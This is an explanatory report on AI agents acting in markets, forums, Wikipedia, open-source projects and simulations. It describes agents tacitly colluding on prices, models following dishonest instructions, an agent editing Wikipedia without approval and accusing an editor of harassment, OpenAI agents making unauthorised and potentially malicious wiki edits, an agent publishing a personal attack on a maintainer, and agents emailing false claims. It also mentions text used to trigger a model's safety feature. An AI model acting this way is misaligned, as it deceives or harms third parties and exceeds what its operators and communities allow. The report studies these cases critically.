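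The researchers then changed one feature at a time. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history lowered prices most, although individual runs varied widely. This fits the theory, since a seller who can't see a rival's price can't easily punish a cut. The agents' notes also fit the theory. Agents discussed the rival in 96% to 99% of their notes when they had the full history and could see its prices, compared with 3% to 6% when they had only summaries and couldn't see its prices.

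Whether prices stay high also depends on the rival. One conventional pricing program kept its price just below a language model's high price and took 71% of the profits over 300 rounds. After about 200 rounds, the language model stopped pricing high, and prices fell.

People worried about pricing software before language models existed. *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion* (Schildknecht, 2026) confirmed a well-known 2020 result that simple learning programs can teach themselves to keep prices high and to punish a rival that undercuts them. But these programs need long training, and with many other kinds of program, prices move towards cost. A language model can keep prices high within a few hundred rounds with no training for the task, so any shop owner who uses one could keep prices high without meaning to.

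All these markets are simulations with a handful of sellers, and the customers follow a formula. The simulations show that agents can keep prices high without being told to, but not how often real shops' agents do.

### Asking a machine to cheat

A person who tells an agent to get the largest possible tax refund has not asked it to lie, but may prefer not to know how it gets the refund. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether delegating in this way makes people less honest. They had people instruct machines to do tasks in which cheating paid. People sought more cheating when they didn't have to tell the machine exactly what to do.

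Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language for language models and for human agents. People did not always ask the machines to cheat more than they asked the humans, but the machines were far more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Delegating to a machine can therefore increase cheating even if people's requests stay the same. Explicit bans on cheating at the particular task made the models follow dishonest instructions less often, but usually did not stop them.

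Part of this effect comes from delegation itself, not from AI. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment in which people who could choose someone to share money on their behalf tended to pick whoever would give away the least. It also cites a study in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a person.

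Yet in its own experiment, people who delegated to artificial agents acted more generously in a game where the whole group risks a loss if its members contribute too little. The difference may lie in what each task rewards. Cheating benefits one person at another's expense, whereas contributing to avoid a shared loss also protects the contributor's own money. Delegation may make it easier to pursue whatever the task rewards, without the temptation or embarrassment people feel in the moment.

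The sellers in Tang and colleagues' market had the kind of vague goal that worries Köbis and colleagues. One model exaggerated far more than the other four under the same instruction, so an owner who sets such a goal leaves the agent's honesty largely up to the model.

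## What do agents do on a forum of their own, and how much of it is their doing?

In the simulated markets, researchers wrote each agent's instructions and could compare them with the agent's behavior. On Moltbook, the message board where Ash revealed its secret for the second time, thousands of strangers write the instructions, and outsiders see only the posts.

Moltbook works much like the discussion site Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote in topic groups called "submolts", while people are supposed only to watch. Matt Schlicht, the head of an AI shopping start-up, opened it on 28 January 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta Platforms to acquire AI social network Moltbook for Agentic AI chops*, he built it in a weekend by having an AI write the code. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw. Once an owner has sent an agent to Moltbook, the agent fetches a checklist from the site's server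 at each heartbeat and works through it.

### A religion, a manifesto and an open database

Within days of Moltbook's launch, agents had apparently founded a religion called Crustafarianism, debated their own consciousness and proposed a secret language. A post titled "The AI Manifesto: Total Purge" complained that humans had used agents as slaves. Elon Musk saw the launch as the "very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was also impressed, but later called the site a "dumpster fire". In The Independent's *Security concerns and skepticism are bursting the bubble of Moltbook*, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said he thought people had written some of the posts and AI the others, in some cases on topics that people chose.

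Then it emerged that Moltbook had left its database open to the public. Anyone could take an agent's access key and post as that agent, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. The database held 1.5 million keys, over 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private messages. Moltbook took the site offline, fixed the flaw and reset the keys. The account name on a post from before the reset doesn't establish who wrote it.

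The security company Wiz, which examined the database, also found that the claimed 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 agents per account. Li (2026) notes in *The Moltbook Illusion* that a simple program could have registered any number more.

In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) seemed to find the opposite. They collected 40 days of activity up to 9 March and found 106,916 accounts on the social network X linked to agents, nearly all of them to exactly one agent. Both findings can be true because most registered agents never did anything, and only about 121,000 had posted by then. Some people may still have run several agents, since one person can open several X accounts, and 71% of the linked accounts had a default picture and no description.

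### Telling agents from owners by the clock

Li used the timing of posts to try to separate agents that acted on their own from agents that people had prompted. At first, Moltbook told agents to check the site every four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would therefore post at fairly even intervals, while a person would prompt it at irregular times. Li measured this regularity with the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the mean gap.

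Suppose one agent's gaps are 3.8, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.1 hours. Their mean is 4.0 hours and their standard deviation is about 0.12, so the coefficient of variation is 0.03. Another agent's gaps are 0.1, 0.3, 1.6 and 12 hours. Their mean is 3.5 hours and their standard deviation is about 4.9, so the coefficient is 1.4.

Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1 as human-influenced and the rest as unclear. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts in the forum's first two weeks, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and 29.9% were unclear. Another 46,094 accounts had posted too little to classify.

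### Other causes of irregular timing

A heartbeat determines when an agent checks the site, but the agent decides whether to post. If it posts at random on a share *p* of its checks, the coefficient is √(1 − *p*), which is below 0.5 only if the agent posts on more than three quarters of its checks. The table shows how Li's method would classify four agents that nobody ever prompts.

| Behaviour | Gaps between posts | Coefficient | Classification |
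|---|---|---|---|
| Posts at every four-hourly check | always 4 hours | 0 | autonomous |
| Posts at random on a quarter of its checks | 4 hours, 8 hours, 12 hours and so on | 0.87 | unclear |
| Posts every four hours, but the site closes once | ten of 4 hours, one of 44 hours | 1.5 | human-influenced |
| Switches from four-hourly to half-hourly posts | ten of 4 hours, forty of half an hour | 1.2 | human-influenced |

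The last two cases are realistic. According to Li, the shutdown after the security failure lasted 44 hours. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that Moltbook shortened the interval between checks from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. Both events fell within the two weeks Li studied, and Li describes no correction for either.

Zerhoudi and colleagues even read irregular timing as a sign of automation. Among the 100 busiest accounts that were still active in March, 99 had irregular timing. Their median gaps were under four minutes, and over a quarter of the gaps were shorter than a second. Nobody prompts an agent that fast, but a program can post in bursts and then pause. The program may not be an agent making its own decisions, since a person may have written both the program and the text it posts.

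Li looked for support in two other signals: whether posts read like promotion or a completed task, and whether the owner's X account looked disposable. In the first version of the study, both were weakly related to timing in the expected direction. In the expanded version, the relation fell to 0.04 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. Li then treated the signals as measures of different things and relied on the shutdown for validation.

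### What the shutdown can prove

Because Moltbook had reset every key, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that people were operating the irregular accounts.

The 36.9% is much lower than the 54.8% in the full sample because it comes from the first version of the study, which ended on 5 February and classified any account with at least three posts. The expanded version covers two weeks and requires five. The 36.9% is the right baseline for the 87.7%, which also comes from the first version. But the classification is unstable, since a longer period and a stricter minimum raised the share of "human-influenced" accounts by about half. If the 87.7% also held in the full sample, early returners would exceed the baseline by 33 percentage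 points instead of 51.

A more basic problem is that the shutdown itself could have produced the result. An agent that posted before the shutdown and came back soon afterwards has a very long gap in its record, like the third agent in the table, while agents that posted only before or only after do not. Unless Li removed that gap, early returners would look more irregular than the rest even if nobody had prompted any of the agents.

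An agent's quick return also depends on an attentive owner, who may reconnect it and then leave it alone. It is also unclear whether the site closed completely. Li's start and end times are about 68 hours apart, while 44 hours would fit a start one day later. Either way, the forum should have been closed on 2 February, but Li's data include 101 comments from four accounts that day.

Li acknowledges having no accounts known to be autonomous or human-run to check the labels against, and warns that errors may remain because the work took under three weeks. The 15.3% and 54.8% are best read as measures of how evenly accounts posted, not of how many agents were acting on their own.

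Timing is stronger evidence that accounts share an operator. The same four accounts wrote 32% of all comments up to 5 February, almost all on that last day. When several of them commented on one post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. One operator running a script is by far the most likely explanation. Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded that Moltbook had no bot farms because each X account had one agent, but an operator with four X accounts could run four agents.

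### Who started the religion?

Li also looked for the first account to post about each of six viral themes. Three of these accounts, including those behind the consciousness claims and Crustafarianism, had irregular timing. The one behind the anti-human posts was in the unclear range, and two had posted too little to classify. Since none was clearly autonomous, Li concludes that people probably staged the most famous posts through agents.

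That may be right, but four classified accounts are too few to show it. In that version of the study, 26.5% of classified accounts counted as autonomous, so four picked at random would include no autonomous ones about 29% of the time.

Li adds that anti-human posts fell from 0.43% of all posts before the shutdown to 0.14% after it, as one would expect if they depended on people's prompting. But posts with the phrase "my human" also fell, from 17.2% to 7.0%. Li thinks this was because the shutdown disrupted the suggestions in Moltbook's instructions that agents share something they had helped their human with. If a drop can have either cause, the drop in anti-human posts isn't enough to show that people were behind the manifestos.

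### Threads without conversation

Much of the forum was less dramatic than the viral posts. By March, 63.4% of all posts were in a single group called "general", and Zerhoudi and colleagues classified 64.1% of those as automated messages that created cryptocurrency tokens. These messages made up about two fifths of all posts on the site.

Studies of the forum's network found little conversation. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 85.6% of threads with comments, no comment ever received a reply. Moltbook's data feed left out some deeply nested comments, so both figures may be somewhat too high. Agents also seldom commented on the posts of agents who had commented on theirs. This happened in 1.1% of cases in Li's data and 3.3% in the later data, compared with roughly 20% to 60% on human platforms.

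Attention was very unequal. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, found that a tenth of the agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. Reputation points were even more concentrated. The Gini index measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one account has everything. Zerhoudi and colleagues report 0.935 in one place and 0.966 in another, and the account with the most points had posted four times.

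The studies differ on whether the agents formed communities. Hou and Ji found clusters of accounts that interacted mostly with each other, more than chance would produce. Zerhoudi and colleagues looked at subject matter and found that 92.5% of the groups with at least ten posts covered nearly every topic, and that the travel group contained nothing about travel. Agents may cluster because they see the same posts at the same time, rather than because they share an interest.

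Researchers also disagree about whether people are part of this society. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats Moltbook as a place that runs without human involvement. Hou and Ji call it a hybrid of humans and AI, because people design the agents and write their goals. The second description fits the evidence better. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), two of the three accounts that did most to connect other accounts belonged to one culture magazine.

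Researchers disagree about whether to compare agents with people. Ting (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, considers the comparison not very useful because agents have different motives and ways of communicating. But without it, it is hard to know which patterns are peculiar to agents. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of what accounts claimed about AI identity, lists the lack of a human comparison as its most important gap. The study also did not check that the accounts were non-human.

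### What the checklist explains

Some of these patterns come from Moltbook's instruction files rather than from the owners or the models. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of the files and measured what changed after each revision. Every example of how to post used the "general" group, which helps explain why most posts ended up there. Until March, the checklist had no step for reading replies to one's own posts, and 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads. After a revision added an instruction not to post just because time had passed, daily posts fell by 48%.

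Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents ignore general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it becomes a step on the checklist. The evidence for this is mixed. The March version made replying to comments the top priority, but the share of threads in which authors took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. It also told agents to upvote whatever they enjoyed, but the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. The data end four days after the archived copy that the researchers used to date this change, so larger effects could have come later. The researchers also had no comparison group that kept the old instructions, so other events on a fast-changing site may have contributed to the drop in posts.

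Even so, the findings make it harder to classify posts as either human or autonomous. When nobody prompts a particular post, the owner may still have written the agent's personality, Moltbook may have suggested the topic, and the model may have chosen the words. Readers can't identify these influences from the post's timing.

### How agents describe people

The manifestos raised the question of how agents on the forum usually write about humans. In *How Agents Represent Humans* (August 2026), Xu, Wu and Chang searched 1.1 million posts for sentences that generalise about people. They had GPT-5.1 label 17,343 candidates, and its labels agreed well with those of three human readers on a sample of 280.

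About 10,900 of the sentences made a general claim about humans. Roughly half were mostly neutral descriptions, such as the claim that people assume memory makes them who they are. The other 5,248 each judged humans on competence, morality, friendliness or autonomy. Competence accounted for 68.5% of these judgements, and typical complaints were that people are slow, forget things or can't check work at a machine's speed. The other three qualities accounted for between 9% and 13% each.

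Of the 5,248 judgements, 73% were negative. Xu and colleagues also give a rate of 40% to 46%, which seems to include neutral descriptions in the total. Either figure could give a false impression of the forum, because the candidate sentences came from only 1.4% of posts. The search covered only particular sentence patterns, so it will have missed some generalisations, but most posts were evidently about something else.

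A few posts went further, describing human supervision as a leash or proposing ways to manipulate an owner. Xu and colleagues looked for signs that such language spreads. They found 36 posts that used insults like "meatbags" and received comments. In 11 of these threads a commenter used a similar word, and five of those commenters had never used one before. The commenters may have been imitating the posts, but with so few cases and no comparison with threads that lacked the insults, it could be coincidence.

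Xu and colleagues treat all the posts as the agents' own. They checked whether a few busy accounts were responsible for the results, and found that no account wrote more than 4.2% of the sentences in any category. A single prankster is therefore unlikely, but many owners could have given their agents a grumpy personality, or the models could be repeating what people have written about robots and their masters. Without a human forum for comparison, it is also unclear whether agents are harsher about humans than humans are.

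### The forum under Meta

Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026 for an undisclosed price and moved Moltbook's team into its AI division. At the time, Moltbook claimed about 2.8 million agents. By June it claimed 2.9 million and listed about 207,000 of them as verified by a human owner. The number of active agents is probably far smaller, since over 90% of those that had done at least five things on the site had gone silent by early March.

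Moltbook was still open in late summer. Since February, it has required agents to solve a maths puzzle in garbled text before a post appears, to keep people out. A person can get past this by giving the puzzle to an AI. In the week after Moltbook introduced the puzzle, the share of posts marked as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%, although the forum loosened its rules on following other agents at the same time. Xu and colleagues' data, the most recent in any of these studies, end on 9 April and so cover only the first month under Meta.

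## What happens when agents enter communities that people built?

A worthless post on Moltbook mostly wastes other agents' time, but on Wikipedia or in an open-source software project, volunteers have to read each submission and decide whether to keep it. Many of these communities now receive contributions from agents, often without asking for them.

### An unapproved editor on Wikipedia

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing the English Wikipedia and writing new articles, mostly about AI safety and forecasting. Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, operated the account, which was an agent running on Claude and OpenClaw. According to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026), the agent said it had chosen its own topics and that nobody had reviewed its edits in advance.

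Wikipedia editors at first let some of the agent's changes stand. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes what followed. On 6 March, volunteers who check new articles recognised one of the agent's articles as AI-written. The agent admitted that it was an AI and wrote on its user page that it took responsibility for the accuracy of its work, though editors had no way to enforce that promise against a program. An administrator blocked it because it had not applied for the approval that Wikipedia requires of bots.

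Days later, the administrator asked the agent what its purpose had been. It answered at length and named its operator. Wikipedia forbids editors to reveal each other's identities, but it was unclear who had broken the rule, or whether the name was correct.

An editor had earlier silenced the agent by posting text that triggers a safety feature in Claude. A second attempt failed, and the editor found signs that the operator had changed the agent's code in between. The agent then accused the editor of harassment and of calling it "clanker", a slur. It soon lost access to its talk page as well.

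On its blog, the agent complained that editors had questioned "whether I was real enough to have made those choices". According to Gizmodo, it also acknowledged that the block followed Wikipedia's policies. Jacobs said he might have suggested that the agent write about the episode, according to Particle's *Wikipedia Blocks AI Agent as Editors Enforce New Ban on LLM-Written Text*. Together with the change to the agent's code, this suggests that a person was behind at least some of its resistance.

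The articles did little damage, but dealing with the agent took up many people's time. Editors had been debating AI agents since mid-February, in a thread that grew to over 140 comments. Some thought the existing rule against "bot-like editing" was enough. Others replied that editors spot bot-like editing by its speed and volume, but an agent can edit at a human pace. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings.

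The next day, Wikipedia adopted a stricter guideline on generated text by a vote of 40 to 2. The old guideline banned only new articles that AI wrote from scratch. Adair (2026) explains in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that the new one also covers text added to existing articles. Editors may still use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model for translation, subject to human oversight. Under the new guideline, editors do not have to check every generated claim, but they still have to recognise generated text.

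### Traffic from OpenAI's agents

The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, investigated its sites after learning that OpenAI's agents had used other organisations' public wikis to coordinate with each other. In October 2026, it reported that agents, which it believes were run by OpenAI, had edited its wikis without approval. Almost all the edits were tests in practice areas, and none were on pages that general readers see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool in ways the Foundation considers potentially malicious. Agents also tried and failed to compromise a public note-taking tool.

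Traffic was the heaviest burden. The agents made millions of requests, including hundreds of thousands of queries to a service that searches Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts. This traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of that service in May.

The Foundation found no evidence that the agents had used its systems to coordinate or had compromised any systems or data. It stressed how hard it was to identify the agents' operators. It wants AI companies to make their agents easy to identify, so that site owners can choose how to deal with them. Engadget's *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity* adds that several technology companies have agreements with the Foundation for more efficient access to its data, but OpenAI does not.

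### The agent and the maintainer

Scott Shambaugh volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code, that would make matplotlib slightly faster. Shambaugh closed it. The agent then published a 1,100-word attack on him and wrote "Judge the code, not the coder" in the discussion, with a link to the attack.

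Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* gives two reasons for the refusal. Matplotlib required a human to be involved in each contribution, and it had set this task aside for beginners. Shambaugh had spent longer describing the task and measuring its benefit than writing the code would have taken. The effort was meant to teach a newcomer who might stay with the project, so it would have been wasted on an agent.

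After further discussion, the maintainers decided that the speed gain was too unreliable to be worth having. One reader of Shambaugh's blog argued that rejecting the code for that reason would have avoided the quarrel, but the maintainers had not reached that conclusion at the time.

By an informal count, about a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where people had followed a link straight to its post. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story, but had to withdraw its article because it contained quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented.

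The operator eventually came forward anonymously, in a statement that Shambaugh published and the AI Incident Database reproduces. The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" in fixing scientific software and denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's personality file described it as a programming "God" and included an instruction not to back down, but no instruction to harm anyone.

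Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. Activity records on his website, The Shamblog, show that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that period. This is good evidence that a program was running, but the operator could have sent it a one-line instruction at any time.

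Even if the operator gave no such instruction, they had set the agent up to answer critics in public without review. The agent apologised, but the attack stayed online, and the operator kept the agent running for six more days. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its account then became inactive.

### What reviewing costs

Agents have made contributions much easier to produce, but volunteers still have to check them. Suppose a project's volunteers have 20 hours a week for reviewing, and each proposal takes half an hour. People send in 30 proposals a week, and then agents start sending another 60, fewer of which are any good.

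| | From people | From agents |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals per week | 30 | 60 |
| Good proposals | 18 | 6 |
| Time to review them all | 15 hours | 30 hours |
| Reviewing time per good proposal | 50 minutes | 5 hours |

Before the agents arrived, the volunteers reviewed every proposal and accepted 18 changes a week. Reviewing all 90 proposals would now take 45 hours. If the volunteers can't tell the two kinds of proposal apart and pick at random, they get through 40 and find about 11 good ones, so the project accepts fewer changes than before even though it receives more good proposals.

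If agents disclose what they are, the volunteers can close each agent proposal after, say, three minutes. That takes three hours a week and leaves enough time to review everything from people, but the project loses the agents' six good proposals. If the agents' proposals were as good as people's, the volunteers would accept 24 proposals a week in their 20 hours, but would still leave 50 unread, including some from beginners who needed an answer.

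Projects most often defend against low-quality AI work by closing pull requests quickly. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, collected 281 policies on AI contributions to open-source projects and found 188 measures against such work. Aggressive closing of pull requests made up 48.4% of the measures, bans on users 20.8% and bans on fully autonomous agents 13.8%.

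Of the policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI for code and 14.9% forbid it. But 67.3% require substantial human involvement, such as understanding and testing the code, and 48.8% require contributors to disclose their use of AI. These rules shift some of the work of checking back to contributors.

Of 92 files devoted entirely to AI rules, 84 were created in 2026. Matplotlib already had its rule when Shambaugh closed the pull request, and nothing in the study links the later policies to that case. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora, 2026), an earlier study of 118 policies, found that 78% allowed AI. The later study's figure was 83.3%, but it covered more projects and more kinds of file, so the rise doesn't show that projects are becoming more welcoming to AI. The later study found no policy in about seven out of eight of the 2,000 popular projects it searched.

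There is little evidence yet on whether the policies work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study in which projects that adopted a policy had more disclosure and fuller discussion during review. The policies may have caused this, or projects that take reviewing seriously may be more likely to adopt one.

### Secret persuasion on Reddit

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to reply to these posts, even though the forum bans AI-generated comments.

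*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post. Personalised replies also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their earlier posts. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the models wrote 16 replies, another model picked the best, and a researcher checked it for harmful content.

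| Reply | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Trained on winning comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human baseline | 3% | 2% to 3% |

Guessing people's personal details, one of the most intrusive parts of the experiment, made no clear difference. The comparison with humans also has weaknesses. The researchers assigned the three AI methods at random, but the human baseline came from ordinary comments, while each AI comment was selected from 16 drafts. They also excluded posts that were later deleted, leaving 478 of 1,061. The Decoder reported 137 deltas for all 1,783 AI comments, or about 8%, so the higher rates depend partly on which comments the analysis included.

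The AI replies also had an unfair advantage, because they could invent a life story. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments that moderators released and found that 42.9% claimed an identity or personal experience. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The experiment can't separate the effect of good arguments from that of false testimony. A delta also doesn't show that someone's opinion changed for long.

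The researchers told the moderators in March, after the experiment ended, and the moderators told the forum in April. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the topic was important and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. The university called the risks minimal but gave the lead researcher a formal warning.

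Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people could still trust that they weren't debating bots. In an interview for Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst said that study participants provide a service and must be told of even low risks.

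The researchers had a stronger case for keeping the experiment secret from individual users than from the moderators. Moderators could have approved a study without revealing which accounts were involved. They say they gladly help researchers who ask first, though they would probably have refused a study that manipulated members. OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were by using a downloaded copy of the forum. This method deceived no members, but it couldn't show how live debates would turn out.

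The dispute arose from a deception that people had designed, not from agents going off course. Reddit banned the accounts, and the researchers decided not to publish. The university's ethics committee had recommended changes to the experiment, but its advice was not legally binding, as 404 Media reported. The committee now plans stricter reviews and will consult online communities beforehand, according to Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*.

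### A village with email

AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, gives agents from several companies their own computers, email accounts and a shared chat, then sets them open-ended goals. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky reports that the agents, with help from people in the chat, raised about $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to a park for a live event. Later, they recruited 39 people for an experiment of their own, but the staff had to step in to keep them from misleading participants about payment and ethics approval.

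Other outsiders had not chosen to take part. *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, by Tekofsky, describes about 300 emails that agents tried to send to charities and games journalists over two weeks. Most contained false claims. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents invented most of the addresses. The charity Heifer International turned down the agents' tool for checking who qualifies for benefits. An agent told the others that this reply was "social proof" of the tool's value, and later emails claimed that the charity was using it around the world.

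In December 2025, the staff asked the agents to do "random acts of kindness", which would count only if the recipients confirmed their appreciation. The agents sent hundreds of thank-you emails to programmers and teachers. They carefully checked that each email had gone out but received almost no sign that anyone was pleased, according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), a log that an AI model summarised. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied, "Stop." Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, was furious.

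In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, Willison (2025) argues that the main problem was that AI Village's staff let agents email strangers without human review, rather than the mistakes the agents made. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, replied that the emails probably wasted little time but agreed that the staff should have acted sooner. He may be right about the time one project wasted, but if thousands of people ran similar agents, a well-known programmer could spend hours a week deleting thank-you emails.

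AI Village now forbids unsolicited contact by its agents. According to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, the rule made it harder for the agents to reach donors in a 2026 fundraiser. It also doesn't stop agents from flooding places where they are allowed to post. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* reports that one agent wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on a small blogging platform for agents.

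### When agents are welcome

Communities have good reasons to accept some automated work. Wikipedia has relied on approved bots for years, and most software projects with an AI policy allow AI-assisted code. A correct bug fix helps the software's users whether a person or an AI wrote the fix. In such cases, "Judge the code, not the coder" is a reasonable demand. It is less reasonable when a task is meant to train beginners, or when somebody has to answer questions about the code a year later.

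Disclosure helped in several of these cases. TomWikiAssist's admission let editors settle its status quickly. The AI Village emails also identified their senders as AI systems, but Pike's anger shows that disclosure doesn't make unwanted contact welcome. A request from the community does more than disclosure to make contact welcome. After the complaints, the AI Village agents stopped emailing strangers and built a web form where people could ask for help.

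They stopped quickly partly because the people running them were easy to find. The staff banned unsolicited emails the day after van Rossum's complaint came to light, whereas Shambaugh had to appeal publicly for an anonymous operator to come forward. Agents also don't always accept correction. Kozobarich describes AI Village agents that spent a day searching for a document that didn't exist. When people told them it didn't exist, the agents trusted their own records of the search instead.

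## How are these deployments studied, and what can each method show?

The Zurich researchers observed how Reddit users respond to AI in real debates, but they deceived people to do it. A simulated forum would have avoided this deception, but its users might have behaved nothing like Reddit's. Other ways of studying agents in groups involve similar trade-offs. The table lists six methods, starting with the one furthest from real life.

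| Method | Question it answers best | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated society | What can agents do under chosen rules? | Treating one run as typical, or simulated people as real ones |
| Laboratory experiment with people | Does one change, such as a label, alter what people do? | Assuming that behaviour in a short game carries over to daily life |
| Randomised field experiment | Does an agent help with real work? | Overlooking its effects on people who did not get it |
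| Live red-teaming | Can this system fail in a particular way? | Reading the number of failures as a rate |
| Records of a public platform | What happens when no researcher steps in? | Mistaking who or what caused it |
| Investigation of an incident | How did this failure come about? | Generalising from the cases that somebody noticed |

### Simulated societies

In a simulated society, software tracks the state of an invented place, passes messages between agents and calculates the effects of their actions. Researchers can change one rule at a time and repeat the run as often as their budget allows.

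In the best-known early example, from 2023, Park and colleagues at Stanford University put 25 "generative agents" into a virtual town called Smallville. The software logged what each agent saw and did, scored the entries to decide which to return to the agent's context, and regularly had the model draw broader conclusions from them. The researchers gave one agent the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited others, the news spread, and five agents turned up.

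The researchers had people judge how believable the agents were. That is a weak test of accuracy, since characters in a good novel are believable too. The agents organised the party themselves, but a researcher had supplied the idea.

Google DeepMind's Concordia, a toolkit also released in 2023, makes such worlds easier to build. It uses a game master, as in tabletop role-playing games. An agent states an action in ordinary words, such as buying bread, and the game master determines whether the shop is open and what happens next. Researchers can therefore describe a new setting instead of programming it. However, the game master usually relies on a language model too. If a strike succeeds in a simulated factory, the cause may be the strikers' tactics or the model's tendency to produce stories in which strikes succeed.

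### Do simulated people match real ones?

When a simulation uses models to stand in for people, rather than to study AI agents themselves, researchers also have to show that the models behave like people. In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) call this validation the central problem of such simulations. They add that language models may make it harder, because their outputs vary at random and it is hard to see what produces them.

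In Dong and Yakura's metaphor experiment, models that received the participants' backgrounds still produced less varied work than the participants did. A simulation with too little variety can go wrong even if it gets the average person right. For example, if a convention changes only when a few stubborn people hold out against it, it will never change in a simulated town without those people.

Researchers can check a simulated platform against a real one by comparing how active users are, who talks to whom and what they write about. A good match makes the simulation more credible, but it doesn't guarantee that simulated users would respond to a new rule as real users would, which is often what the researchers want to know.

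### Eight towns and sixteen days

Emergence, a New York company that builds AI agents for businesses, made a much longer simulation called Emergence World 2, which made headlines in September 2026. According to La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma*, the company set up eight towns of ten agents each. Seven towns each ran on one model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, and the eighth used a mixture. The agents had over 120 tools, real news and New York's weather.

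During the 16-day trial, the researchers staged crises such as phishing attacks and misinformation. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes one town where agents accepted a false report without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. Grok's town died out on the fourth day.

The published accounts describe only one town per model, so differences between the towns may reflect luck rather than differences between the models. Suppose all seven models were equally good at running a town, and any town had a 20% chance of dying out through bad luck. The chance that exactly one town would die out is 7 × 0.2 × 0.8⁶, or about 37%. Observers would then blame that town's model, although it was no worse than the others.

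A large amount of data does not solve this problem. The Bulgarian news report *Нова притеснителна симулация* gives a total of 7.86 million words of conversation, all from eight towns. In one town, an agent began repeating the phrase "ledger remembers who" as a warning that no action would go unpunished. Other agents copied it, and together they used it almost 5,000 times. Those uses are closer to one piece of evidence about the model than to 5,000 independent ones.

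The collapse of Grok's town probably wasn't just bad luck, because a town running on an older Grok model also died out within four days in the company's first experiment. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergence World* that they ran each set-up of that experiment several times with the same broad outcome, though they chart only one "representative" run per town.

Repeated runs can show that Grok's towns die out, but not why. Agents in the first experiment died if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them, so a town could fail because its agents fought or because they handled the energy rules badly. GPT-5-mini's agents all died too, though they committed hardly any crimes.

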